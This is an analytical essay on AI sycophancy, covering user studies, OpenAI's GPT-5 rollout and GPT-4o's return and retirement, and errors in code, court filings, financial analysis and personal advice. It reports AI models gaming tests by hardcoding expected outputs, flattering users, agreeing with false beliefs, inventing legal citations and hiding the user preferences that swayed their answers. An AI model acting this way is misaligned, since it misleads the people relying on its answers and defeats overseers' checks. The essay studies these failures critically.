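People shared the screenshots to ridicule flattery that anyone could recognise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that such flattery is only part of what makes an assistant sycophantic. In the study, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their ratings fell into three groups, which were only weakly to moderately related.

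| Component | What readers noticed | Effect on their opinion of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please | Unfavourable |
| Uncritical agreement | Support for the user's view, with little disagreement or questioning | Mixed |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation | Favourable |

These are correlations, so they don't prove that obsequiousness itself put readers off. The readers were also looking at other people's conversations, as were most of those who laughed at the screenshots, and people may like agreement more when they receive it themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that scandals discourage obvious flattery more than one-sided advice. A bystander may wince when an assistant tells the café owner "you clearly have a gift for this", but is less likely to object to a calm list of four good reasons for a second café that leaves out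 the winter, even though the owner may lose just as much money.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found a similar difference in how users detect flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users readily spotted stock praise, such as a reply that opened by calling their question "fantastic". Uncritical agreement took more work to detect, and some users tested for it by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question with a different slant or comparing ChatGPT's answer with a rival's. Even attentive users could get it wrong. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for the flattery.

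Some users who noticed the flattery switched to another assistant, which should worry a developer. Others wrote custom instructions asking for criticism or learned to skip the compliments, and OpenAI kept them as customers. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the Reddit discussion concerned such instructions, roughly 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy, and roughly 9% expressed serious concerns. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users, and those who never noticed the flattery wouldn't have posted about it.

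A developer that wants to avoid another scandal could therefore remove the gushing praise but leave the model's tendency to agree with users. It might even do this by accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Goldman's article that training a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

There is a little evidence that developers haven't replaced open praise with quiet agreement on a large scale. Conlon and Schwardmann rated flattery and agreement separately in the first replies of models from different years, and found no substantial upward trend in either. If developers had made that switch, the agreement ratings should have risen. But first replies are a limited test, because an assistant can also give way later, when the user pushes back.

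## GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o: users who wanted the warmer model

In August 2025, less than four months after the April rollback, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Users again protested about ChatGPT's tone, and this time many wanted the more flattering model back. Within a day, OpenAI promised paying customers that they could have GPT-4o again. The case is the best public evidence of what happens when a developer reduces flattery in a product with hundreds of millions of users, although the protesters were objecting to several changes at once.

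### How much less GPT-5 flattered

OpenAI took conversations resembling real use, scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In replies to real users sampled during early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

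These are large reductions, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kind of score, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the grader detects. If the grader detected gushing praise more reliably than one-sided advice, the one-sided advice could have remained.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that emerged only over a long conversation.

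### Five days in August

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August and removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Users who reopened old GPT-4o conversations got replies from GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that the company had wanted to simplify the choice of models (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

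Accounts of how long the reversal took differ because it happened in stages. Just before noon Pacific time on Friday 8 August, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Over the weekend, Plus subscribers could get it by turning on a "legacy models" setting (Thurrott, *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*). On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI returned it to the main menu for all paying users. The promise therefore took one day, the first access two or three, and the full return five. OpenAI had responded about as fast in April, when people mocked GPT-4o.

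Some of the protesters missed GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding" that felt human. Others had practical complaints. GPT-5 chose automatically between faster and slower models, and some users suspected that it was sending their questions to cheaper ones. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and one user quoted by Willison relied on it for creative collaboration and roleplay.

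People also dislike losing a familiar product without warning, whatever its personality. Five days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had retired. The protest over GPT-4o is therefore weaker evidence of a taste for flattery than it seems. But Turley did say he was surprised by how strongly people felt about a model's personality, and that change wasn't the only thing they found difficult.

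*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, but there seems to be no public count. Even a modest number could have affected OpenAI's decision, because managers can see the loss at once when a customer cancels on launch day and says why on Reddit.

### The warmer successors

OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. Altman promised a personality that would feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would add small touches such as "Good question", which it distinguished from flattery. OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement gave no figures. A user who copied it into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, complained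 that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model again to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

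That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Turley's message shows that the person in charge of ChatGPT thought the safer model was a commercial problem only two months after its launch. Critics of the market had predicted this pressure. Turley didn't ask for more flattery in the parts of the message that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and a company can also attract daily users with faster answers or better search.

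By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. By late November, users could choose between personalities that included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". On 19 December, the company added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, each with the options "more", "less" and "default" (Ratnam, 2025, *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth, Enthusiasm, Emoji Use*). OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

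Later adjustments went in both directions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January 2026, then made its replies "more measured and grounded" in February. In March it reduced closing teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in the next model, GPT-5.3. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé "trop robotique"* (2026) describes these teasers as a way to prolong the conversation, so OpenAI cut back on something that probably increased use.

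The personality settings let customers segment themselves, so people who want candour can have it without it being forced on anyone else. But a user who is about to make a mistake and hopes to be told it isn't one is unlikely to choose "candid".

### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. The company said that its newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

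The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it includes users who couldn't choose the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only subscribers could select a model. OpenAI, however, counted GPT-4o's users as a share of all users. If, hypothetically, one daily user in twenty were a subscriber, 0.1% of all daily users would be 2% of those who could choose.

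Many people also never change the default, even when they would benefit. Only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 began choosing models automatically, and 24% did within days of the launch, according to figures from Altman quoted in Willison (2025). Someone who mildly preferred GPT-4o might never have opened the menu to find it.

The figure also comes from January, after OpenAI had spent months making the alternatives warmer. Some people may have switched to GPT-5.2 because it now had enough of what they liked about GPT-4o, and others may have left ChatGPT. A low count could therefore mean that few people ever wanted a warmer assistant, or that many did and OpenAI had satisfied them.

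The remaining users protested again, sending thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. GPT-4o was still available to developers through OpenAI's API, and some users tried to build their own version of it that way.

Low use may not have been OpenAI's only reason for retiring GPT-4o. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The first ones predate the retirement. Lawsuits can deter flattery even when customers are happy with it, because a court can award damages even if no one cancels a subscription. If they influenced the decision, the retirement is weaker evidence of what the market wanted.

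### Whether warmth brings agreement with it

Much of this would be harmless if users wanted only warmth, which is a friendly manner and attention to feelings. Harmful sycophancy is about what the assistant endorses, so a warm assistant can still be candid. An assistant can also be sycophantic without any warmth, for example by telling the café owner, "The plan is sound. Proceed."

A study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher suggests that training a model to be warm tends to make it more agreeable too (summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned warmer versions of five models, including GPT-4o, and compared them with the originals on more than 400,000 replies to questions about medicine, false information and conspiracy theories. The warm versions were about 40% more likely to agree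 with a user's false belief.

They also made more mistakes in general, though accounts differ on how many more. The institute puts the increase at 10–30% on important topics, while The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* gives an average rise of 7.43 percentage points, which made a wrong answer about 60% more likely. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and these users may most need a reliable answer.

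Two details strengthen the result. The researchers asked for rewritten replies that kept the exact meaning and factual accuracy of the originals, so the models didn't learn to agree by copying examples full of errors. Accuracy also didn't fall when the researchers trained models to sound colder, so retraining alone can't explain the mistakes.

The study doesn't show that warmth and sycophancy are inseparable, though. The warm examples included language that validated users' feelings, and a model might easily extend this to users' claims. Nothing in the training described in these accounts rewarded the models for correcting people. OpenAI had a sycophancy score it could use for this, and its claim that it made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic is plausible for a change it called subtle. But the claim rests on an unpublished internal result from a company that wanted to reassure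 its critics. It is reasonable to conclude that making a model warmer also makes it agree more with users unless the developer works against this, and that a developer trying to increase its daily users has little incentive to check very hard.

### ChatGPT since the summer of 2026

OpenAI has kept adjusting how readily ChatGPT agrees. In August 2026 it retuned GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, to be more reliable with facts, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The Chinese version, OpenAI's *改善 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,並擴大免費版使用者的存取權* (2026), adds that the model offers a correction when going along with the user wouldn't help. In October, GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol for most paid plans and Luna for free users and the cheap Go plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

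On 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter replies with less "excessively flattering" language. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* gives "Excellent question!" as an example of what should disappear. OpenAI had deliberately added a similar phrase the year before. Two weeks before the update, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people using it.

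Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the less flattering Luna made more factual errors than the version from earlier in October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on mental health situations from 51.73 to 48.68. Replies had become about 12% shorter, which may explain some of the decline. Removing compliments evidently does not ensure more truthful answers. The release note gave no before-and-after results for flattery.

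The update left the main model for paying customers unchanged. So in both episodes, free users got the less flattering product, while subscribers could keep a warmer or chattier one. Khan's version of segmentation suggests the opposite, with candour as the premium product. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-6 Sol may already have flattered less than Luna.

Paying users began to receive GPT-6.2 on 23 November. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) lists improvements in image understanding, web search, following complex instructions and safety in difficult conversations with minors, but not in sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's most capable model at the time, includes a test of whether the model discourages emotional reliance in users under 18. Such tests matter for the people GPT-4o harmed most, but a model could pass them all and still flatter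 the café owner about opening a second shop.

It is uncertain whether sycophancy rose again as ChatGPT became warmer. The best evidence against a full return to GPT-4o's behaviour comes from outside OpenAI. Digital Trends cites research involving City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 warmer. The nonprofit lab Transluce likewise found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. However, determining whether the added warmth increased sycophancy would require comparing these models with the cooler GPT-5 of August 2025, and findings about delusions may not apply to everyday agreement, which is less extreme.

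Users disagree. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier, and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. It may have leaned slightly towards the user, or the second claim may have better support.

### A concession or a reversal

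On one reading, a vocal minority won a temporary concession. GPT-5 remained the default, GPT-4o came back only for subscribers who selected it, and OpenAI removed it for good after six months. Most people kept using a model that flattered much less. People in the blind experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, which suggests that most users lost little from the change.

On the other reading, competition led OpenAI to reverse a reform. It released a safer model, found that the model wasn't connecting with users, and spent the following months making its successors warmer. The size of the Code Orange target supports this, since a 5% rise in daily users is fifty times the 0.1% who were still choosing GPT-4o in January. GPT-4o probably had more loyal users in October, but Turley must have been worried about a much larger group.

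The evidence best fits a partial reversal. OpenAI restored much of the warmth, and outside tests suggest that it kept much of the improvement in safety. The most important question for the café owner is how much ordinary agreement with users returned along with the warmth, and OpenAI could answer it with data it probably already has.

| Data | If a minority won a concession | If competition reversed a reform |
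|---|---|---|
| Return visits after 7 August 2025 | Fell mainly among heavy users of GPT-4o | Also fell among free users who never complained |
| Subscribers choosing GPT-4o | A small share, already shrinking before GPT-5.1 | A larger share, shrinking once warmer models arrived |
| A/B tests of warmer versions | Little effect on return visits | A clear rise in return visits |
| Sycophancy score of each new default model | Stayed near GPT-5's level at launch | Rose back towards GPT-4o's level |

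Return visits by users in an A/B test would be the most informative evidence, because those users don't select themselves the way people who post on Reddit do. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-5 before August and published how much less the model flattered users, but not whether those users came back less often. A test that varied warmth and agreement separately would also show which of the two brings people back.

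## Code, court filings and personal advice: how soon a wrong answer is noticed

Users objected to ChatGPT's praise within a day because anyone could recognise it. A wrong answer can take much longer to notice, depending on what the user does with it. For example, an invented court case in a legal brief may go unnoticed for weeks.

Reputation works only if people notice an error and also blame the right company for it. In the deterrence condition, g < p × δ^d × L, p is the chance that both happen. It equals n × b, where n is the chance that someone notices the error and b is the chance that whoever notices it blames the assistant's developer.

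This example uses the same made-up values as before (g = 10, L = 100 and δ = 0.8) and assumes that 80% of errors come to light after five weeks. If people always blame the developer, its expected loss is about 78, and candour is clearly more profitable. If only one person in ten blames it, the expected loss falls to about 8 and flattery becomes more profitable, although the errors are just as visible.

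| Use | Who notices an error | How soon | Whom they blame | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The programmer who runs it | Minutes, but months for poor design | The assistant's developer | Trained models to take fewer shortcuts, explained faults in public |
| Court filings | Opposing lawyers and judges | Weeks | The person who filed | Built legal tools that look up real cases but still invent some |
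| Personal advice | Often nobody | Months, years or never | Bad luck, the user or, in lawsuits, the developer | Searched their own records for flattery, changed their models |

### Code

Suppose the café owner asks an assistant for a small program that adds up the day's takings. If the total is wrong, it won't match the till, and the owner will know that evening. Professional programmers find out sooner because they write tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. shuji-bonji, who writes about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recommends such automatic checks as a defence against sycophancy, since a compiler's output doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear.

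Programmers nonetheless complained often about flattery in 2025, mostly about one phrase. In the Claude Code bug report *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, a user had typed only "Yes please", which can't be right or wrong, and Claude had replied, "You're absolutely right!" In the thread *Claude Code – how much hype, how much true wizardry?* on a Python programmers' forum, one person remarked that "my screwdriver never sings my praises", and another replied that telling the assistant not to praise would easily fix this.

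Many programmers instructed their coding agents not to flatter them. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) lists rules for such instructions, which ban phrases like "Great idea" and require the agent to evaluate at least one alternative to whatever the user proposes. Vaughan also cites a test by Shah in which such instructions, combined with a second model that criticised the first one's drafts, cut sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4 from 9.6% to 1.4% of 437 difficult scenarios. Anthropic gave Claude Code similar instructions. Copies of its system prompt that users extracted in late 2025 included an instruction to put technical accuracy ahead of validating the user, with "You're absolutely right" as an example of what to avoid.

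A more serious complaint was that models made tests pass without solving the task. Suppose the test for the café program enters sales of 3, 4 and 5 and expects a total of 12. A model can pass it by writing code that returns 12 whenever those three numbers are entered, but the program will fail on the next day's sales. This has much the same effect as agreeing with the user's opinion, because the programmer gets the good news they were hoping for. Vaughan's rules forbid the agent to report that "all tests pass" without listing the tests.

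Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That May, it said its new Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. That is a large improvement in three months, but Anthropic measured it itself, and programmers can't tell from a relative figure how often the new models still cheated.

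Programmers also name the assistant they are complaining about. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny in February 2026, wrote that the team could no longer design for itself and relied heavily on users' feedback. He was responding to complaints about a display change that staff had tried for over a month and most users had preferred. These critics were customers, unlike OpenAI's tone team, and Cherny discussed their objections with them in public.

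In April, another user published a detailed analysis arguing that Claude Code had got worse. Cherny replied that one suspected change only hid the model's reasoning from the screen. Later that month, Anthropic published a post-mortem describing real faults. Willison (2026) quotes the part about a change on 26 March, which was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the change cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

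That fault was unrelated to flattery, but it shows how much pressure these customers can apply. They noticed a decline, blamed Anthropic and got a technical explanation within about a month. Even people who work with the product all day, though, can notice a decline without knowing its cause.

Some errors in code stay hidden much longer. Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. A program can also work but be so badly organised that every later change takes longer, a problem programmers call technical debt. According to shuji-bonji, an agreeable assistant can make this worse by accepting the programmer's judgment that "it works, so it's fine", or by going along with a wrong guess about a bug's cause and sending the search in the wrong direction.

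Months later, several people may have changed the code, and whoever repairs it may not know that an assistant approved the design. A reviewer of open-source projects wrote in the same Python thread that novices using AI submit work that "might be randomly correct", while experienced people make mistakes they would never have made without it. The volunteers who review such work bear much of the burden, but they didn't choose the assistant and can't cancel the subscription. On questions of design, then, code is closer to personal advice than the example of the failed test suggests.

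### Court filings

Lawyers' errors with AI are easy to count because judges write about them. The best-known kind is the invented citation, in which a chatbot makes up a court case that sounds real. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin and cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

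The database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 on 10 October 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Readers can't tell from these figures whether assistants invent cases more or less often than they used to, because lawyers also use them far more. Charlotin tracks only decisions that discuss the problem, so the database omits inventions that nobody noticed.

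Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for such errors. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which one side wrote that a key case cited by the other seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". The lawyers who had cited it pointed out that it was only one of 58 citations. Their opponents then found 14 places where cited cases didn't support what the brief claimed. Judges also find errors. A Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations while reviewing a motion, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A clerk had already caught others in the first draft, but the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and then filed the result without reading it.

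Punishment takes longer than detection. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. By 22 August he was answering the judge's questions under oath. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026. In October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the fees and costs of the attorney who had reported the problem, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

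In all these cases the court punished the people who filed the document or their client, because professional rules make a lawyer who signs a filing responsible for everything in it. An official of the State Bar of California told Straight Arrow News, for *Is it real or is it AI?*, that lawyers remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Courts often don't record which assistant was involved. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 466 list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". A lawyer reading those decisions would learn to check citations but not which product to avoid.

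Blaming lawyers for invented cases gives them a strong reason to pay for an assistant that doesn't invent them, since they risk fines and ruined reputations. Vendors do sell legal tools that search real case law before answering, and this has probably helped. Charlotin's data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable than general chatbots, according to The Straits Times, but they still make things up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33%, and between 30 and 40 of the entries in Vaquill's count name a product sold to lawyers.

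The pressure is also weaker than the headlines suggest. When American courts ordered lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000, which is small for a firm that saves many hours of research. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves. Many of them use a general chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may never file another case, so vendors of legal software have little to gain by winning their trust.

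### Invented cases and flattering ones

A model can invent a legal case even for a user who has expressed no opinion, because citations follow a pattern that is easy to imitate. It can also invent one to flatter a user who wants support for a position that the law doesn't support. If the café owner asks for cases proving that a landlord must refund a deposit, and there are none, a candid assistant says so. A sycophantic one can invent a case, or cite real cases that have little to do with the dispute and call the claim strong.

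The second kind of answer is much harder to catch. Free tools can check whether a cited case exists, but Hicks notes that someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Hicks also notes that spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the client's case, and people representing themselves don't have one. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a Washington state judge who had to explain to a litigant that the law in her document, apparently written by a chatbot, was accurately cited but irrelevant. If a chatbot had told her that her argument was good, she would have learned that it wasn't only when she got to court.

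A ruling that a Mississippi federal judge issued with help from AI may reflect both fabrication and flattery by the AI. It cited an appeal decision that didn't exist and contained made-up excerpts from the law in dispute. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case, writing that he, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to suit a policy agenda (Dechert, *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026). The appeals judges were criticising a colleague rather than testing a model, so the case only suggests how fabrication and flattery might interact.

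Developers can measure some of the less visible errors themselves. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These mistakes are the opposite of flattery, but they are also hard to notice because they look like ordinary legal writing and the cases cited are real.

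### Financial analysis that nobody rechecks

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that professional work is generally as easy to check as it is in law and programming. The researchers, who work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. The models had to find the relevant figures and calculate an answer, so anyone with the report could check whether the answer was correct.

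The researchers tried to sway the models in two ways. In one, a user disputed the model's answer and asked it to try again, in some trials also proposing a wrong answer. In the other, the model received information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer. For example, an analyst whose profile showed long-standing enthusiasm for a company might ask the model to calculate whether the company's profit margin had risen. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models on the simpler of two benchmarks.

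| Model | No influence | User disputes the answer (two versions) | Profile conflicts with the answer | Same profile, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% and 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% and 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% and 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% and 66% | 32% | 65% |

Most models stayed fairly accurate under open disagreement, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45% in one version. The profiles reduced accuracy far more. Longer prompts can't explain this, because accuracy stayed at 80% or higher when neutral information was added. The last column shows the results when a second model was used to remove the biasing details before the first model received them, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

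On this benchmark, between 52% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, also did not mention the user preferences that had influenced them. On the harder benchmark, where models worked as agents, Claude Opus 4.5 was 66% accurate with the profile in the prompt and 65% accurate without it. But when it got the same kind of information from a memory tool, its accuracy fell to 54%, and none of its wrong answers mentioned the influence.

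Zhao and colleagues wrote the profiles to contradict the right answers, so a bank should not expect the same error rates in ordinary use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But many assistants now remember their users, and the finding fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result that adding a user profile increased sycophancy.

An analyst could catch such an error by opening the financial report and redoing the calculation. But analysts use an assistant to avoid that work, and they have the least reason to check an answer they expected. No opposing counsel reviews the spreadsheet, as one would a court filing. If the investment later does badly, the analyst can blame the economy or the company's managers. The ability to check work matters for reputation only if someone who isn't already pleased with the answer checks it.

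### What Anthropic found in a million conversations

People often have nothing to check personal advice against. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude flatters people who ask for such advice. Its researchers took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They then used an automatic grader to check for signs of sycophancy, such as giving way when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

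Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Common patterns were agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping people to see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others, and people pushed back most often about relationships. A complaint about code usually points to a real error, but a complaint about personal advice might just as easily mean that Claude said something true and unwelcome. A developer that treated every complaint as evidence of a mistake would train Claude to be less candid.

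Anthropic's grader rated the stakes as high or very high in 94% of legal questions, 82% of parenting questions and 81% of health questions, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026). Parents were among the least likely to push back, doing so in only 7.9% of conversations. Even where the stakes were very high, Claude mentioned its limits in only 72% of cases.

Anthropic used what it had learned to train its next models. It identified how people pressure Claude, such as by criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that included this pressure. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model.

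To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and improved on other subjects too. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new training contributed, because much else had changed between the two models. The conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic used these clicks to find examples of flattery for its test, not as a reward in training, which is how OpenAI had used such clicks when it got a more flattering model.

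The study suggests a way to find errors that users don't notice, without waiting for someone to suffer a visible loss. A developer can search hundreds of thousands of conversations and find that its model takes the user's side suspiciously often, a pattern no single user could see. But this works only if the developer chooses to look, and Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, risked less than a company that depends on consumers would. Anthropic also decided what to fix first, and it left spirituality for later, despite the higher rate, because far fewer people asked about it.

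Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards, and they propose interviewing users to find out. They measured how often Claude flattered people, but not how often the flattery led to a bad decision. A café owner who followed flattering advice and lost their savings would look the same in this data as one who ignored it.

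### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Sometimes the harm is serious enough that relatives read the transcripts. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, asked GPT-4o in January 2026 about reducing her medication. According to her parents' complaint, it first recommended medical supervision but later drew up a plan for stopping the drug completely and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died in February, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October (IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026)). The allegations are unproven, and the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't replace professional care and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she is thought to have died.

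About nine months passed between the advice and the lawsuit. Without the saved conversations, her parents might never have connected the two. Unlike spoken advice from a friend, chat logs leave a record that people can use to assign blame, but only if someone has a reason to read them.

Many other families have sued. A California court decided in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, and by 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The request to coordinate them included eight of the earliest cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). The plaintiffs argue that a "sycophantic design" led ChatGPT to reinforce delusions and endorse suicidal thoughts.

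State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general, including Arizona's, followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. Their examples of harm include bad tax advice as well as violence and suicide, so a state could in principle sue over everyday errors that no individual would take to court.

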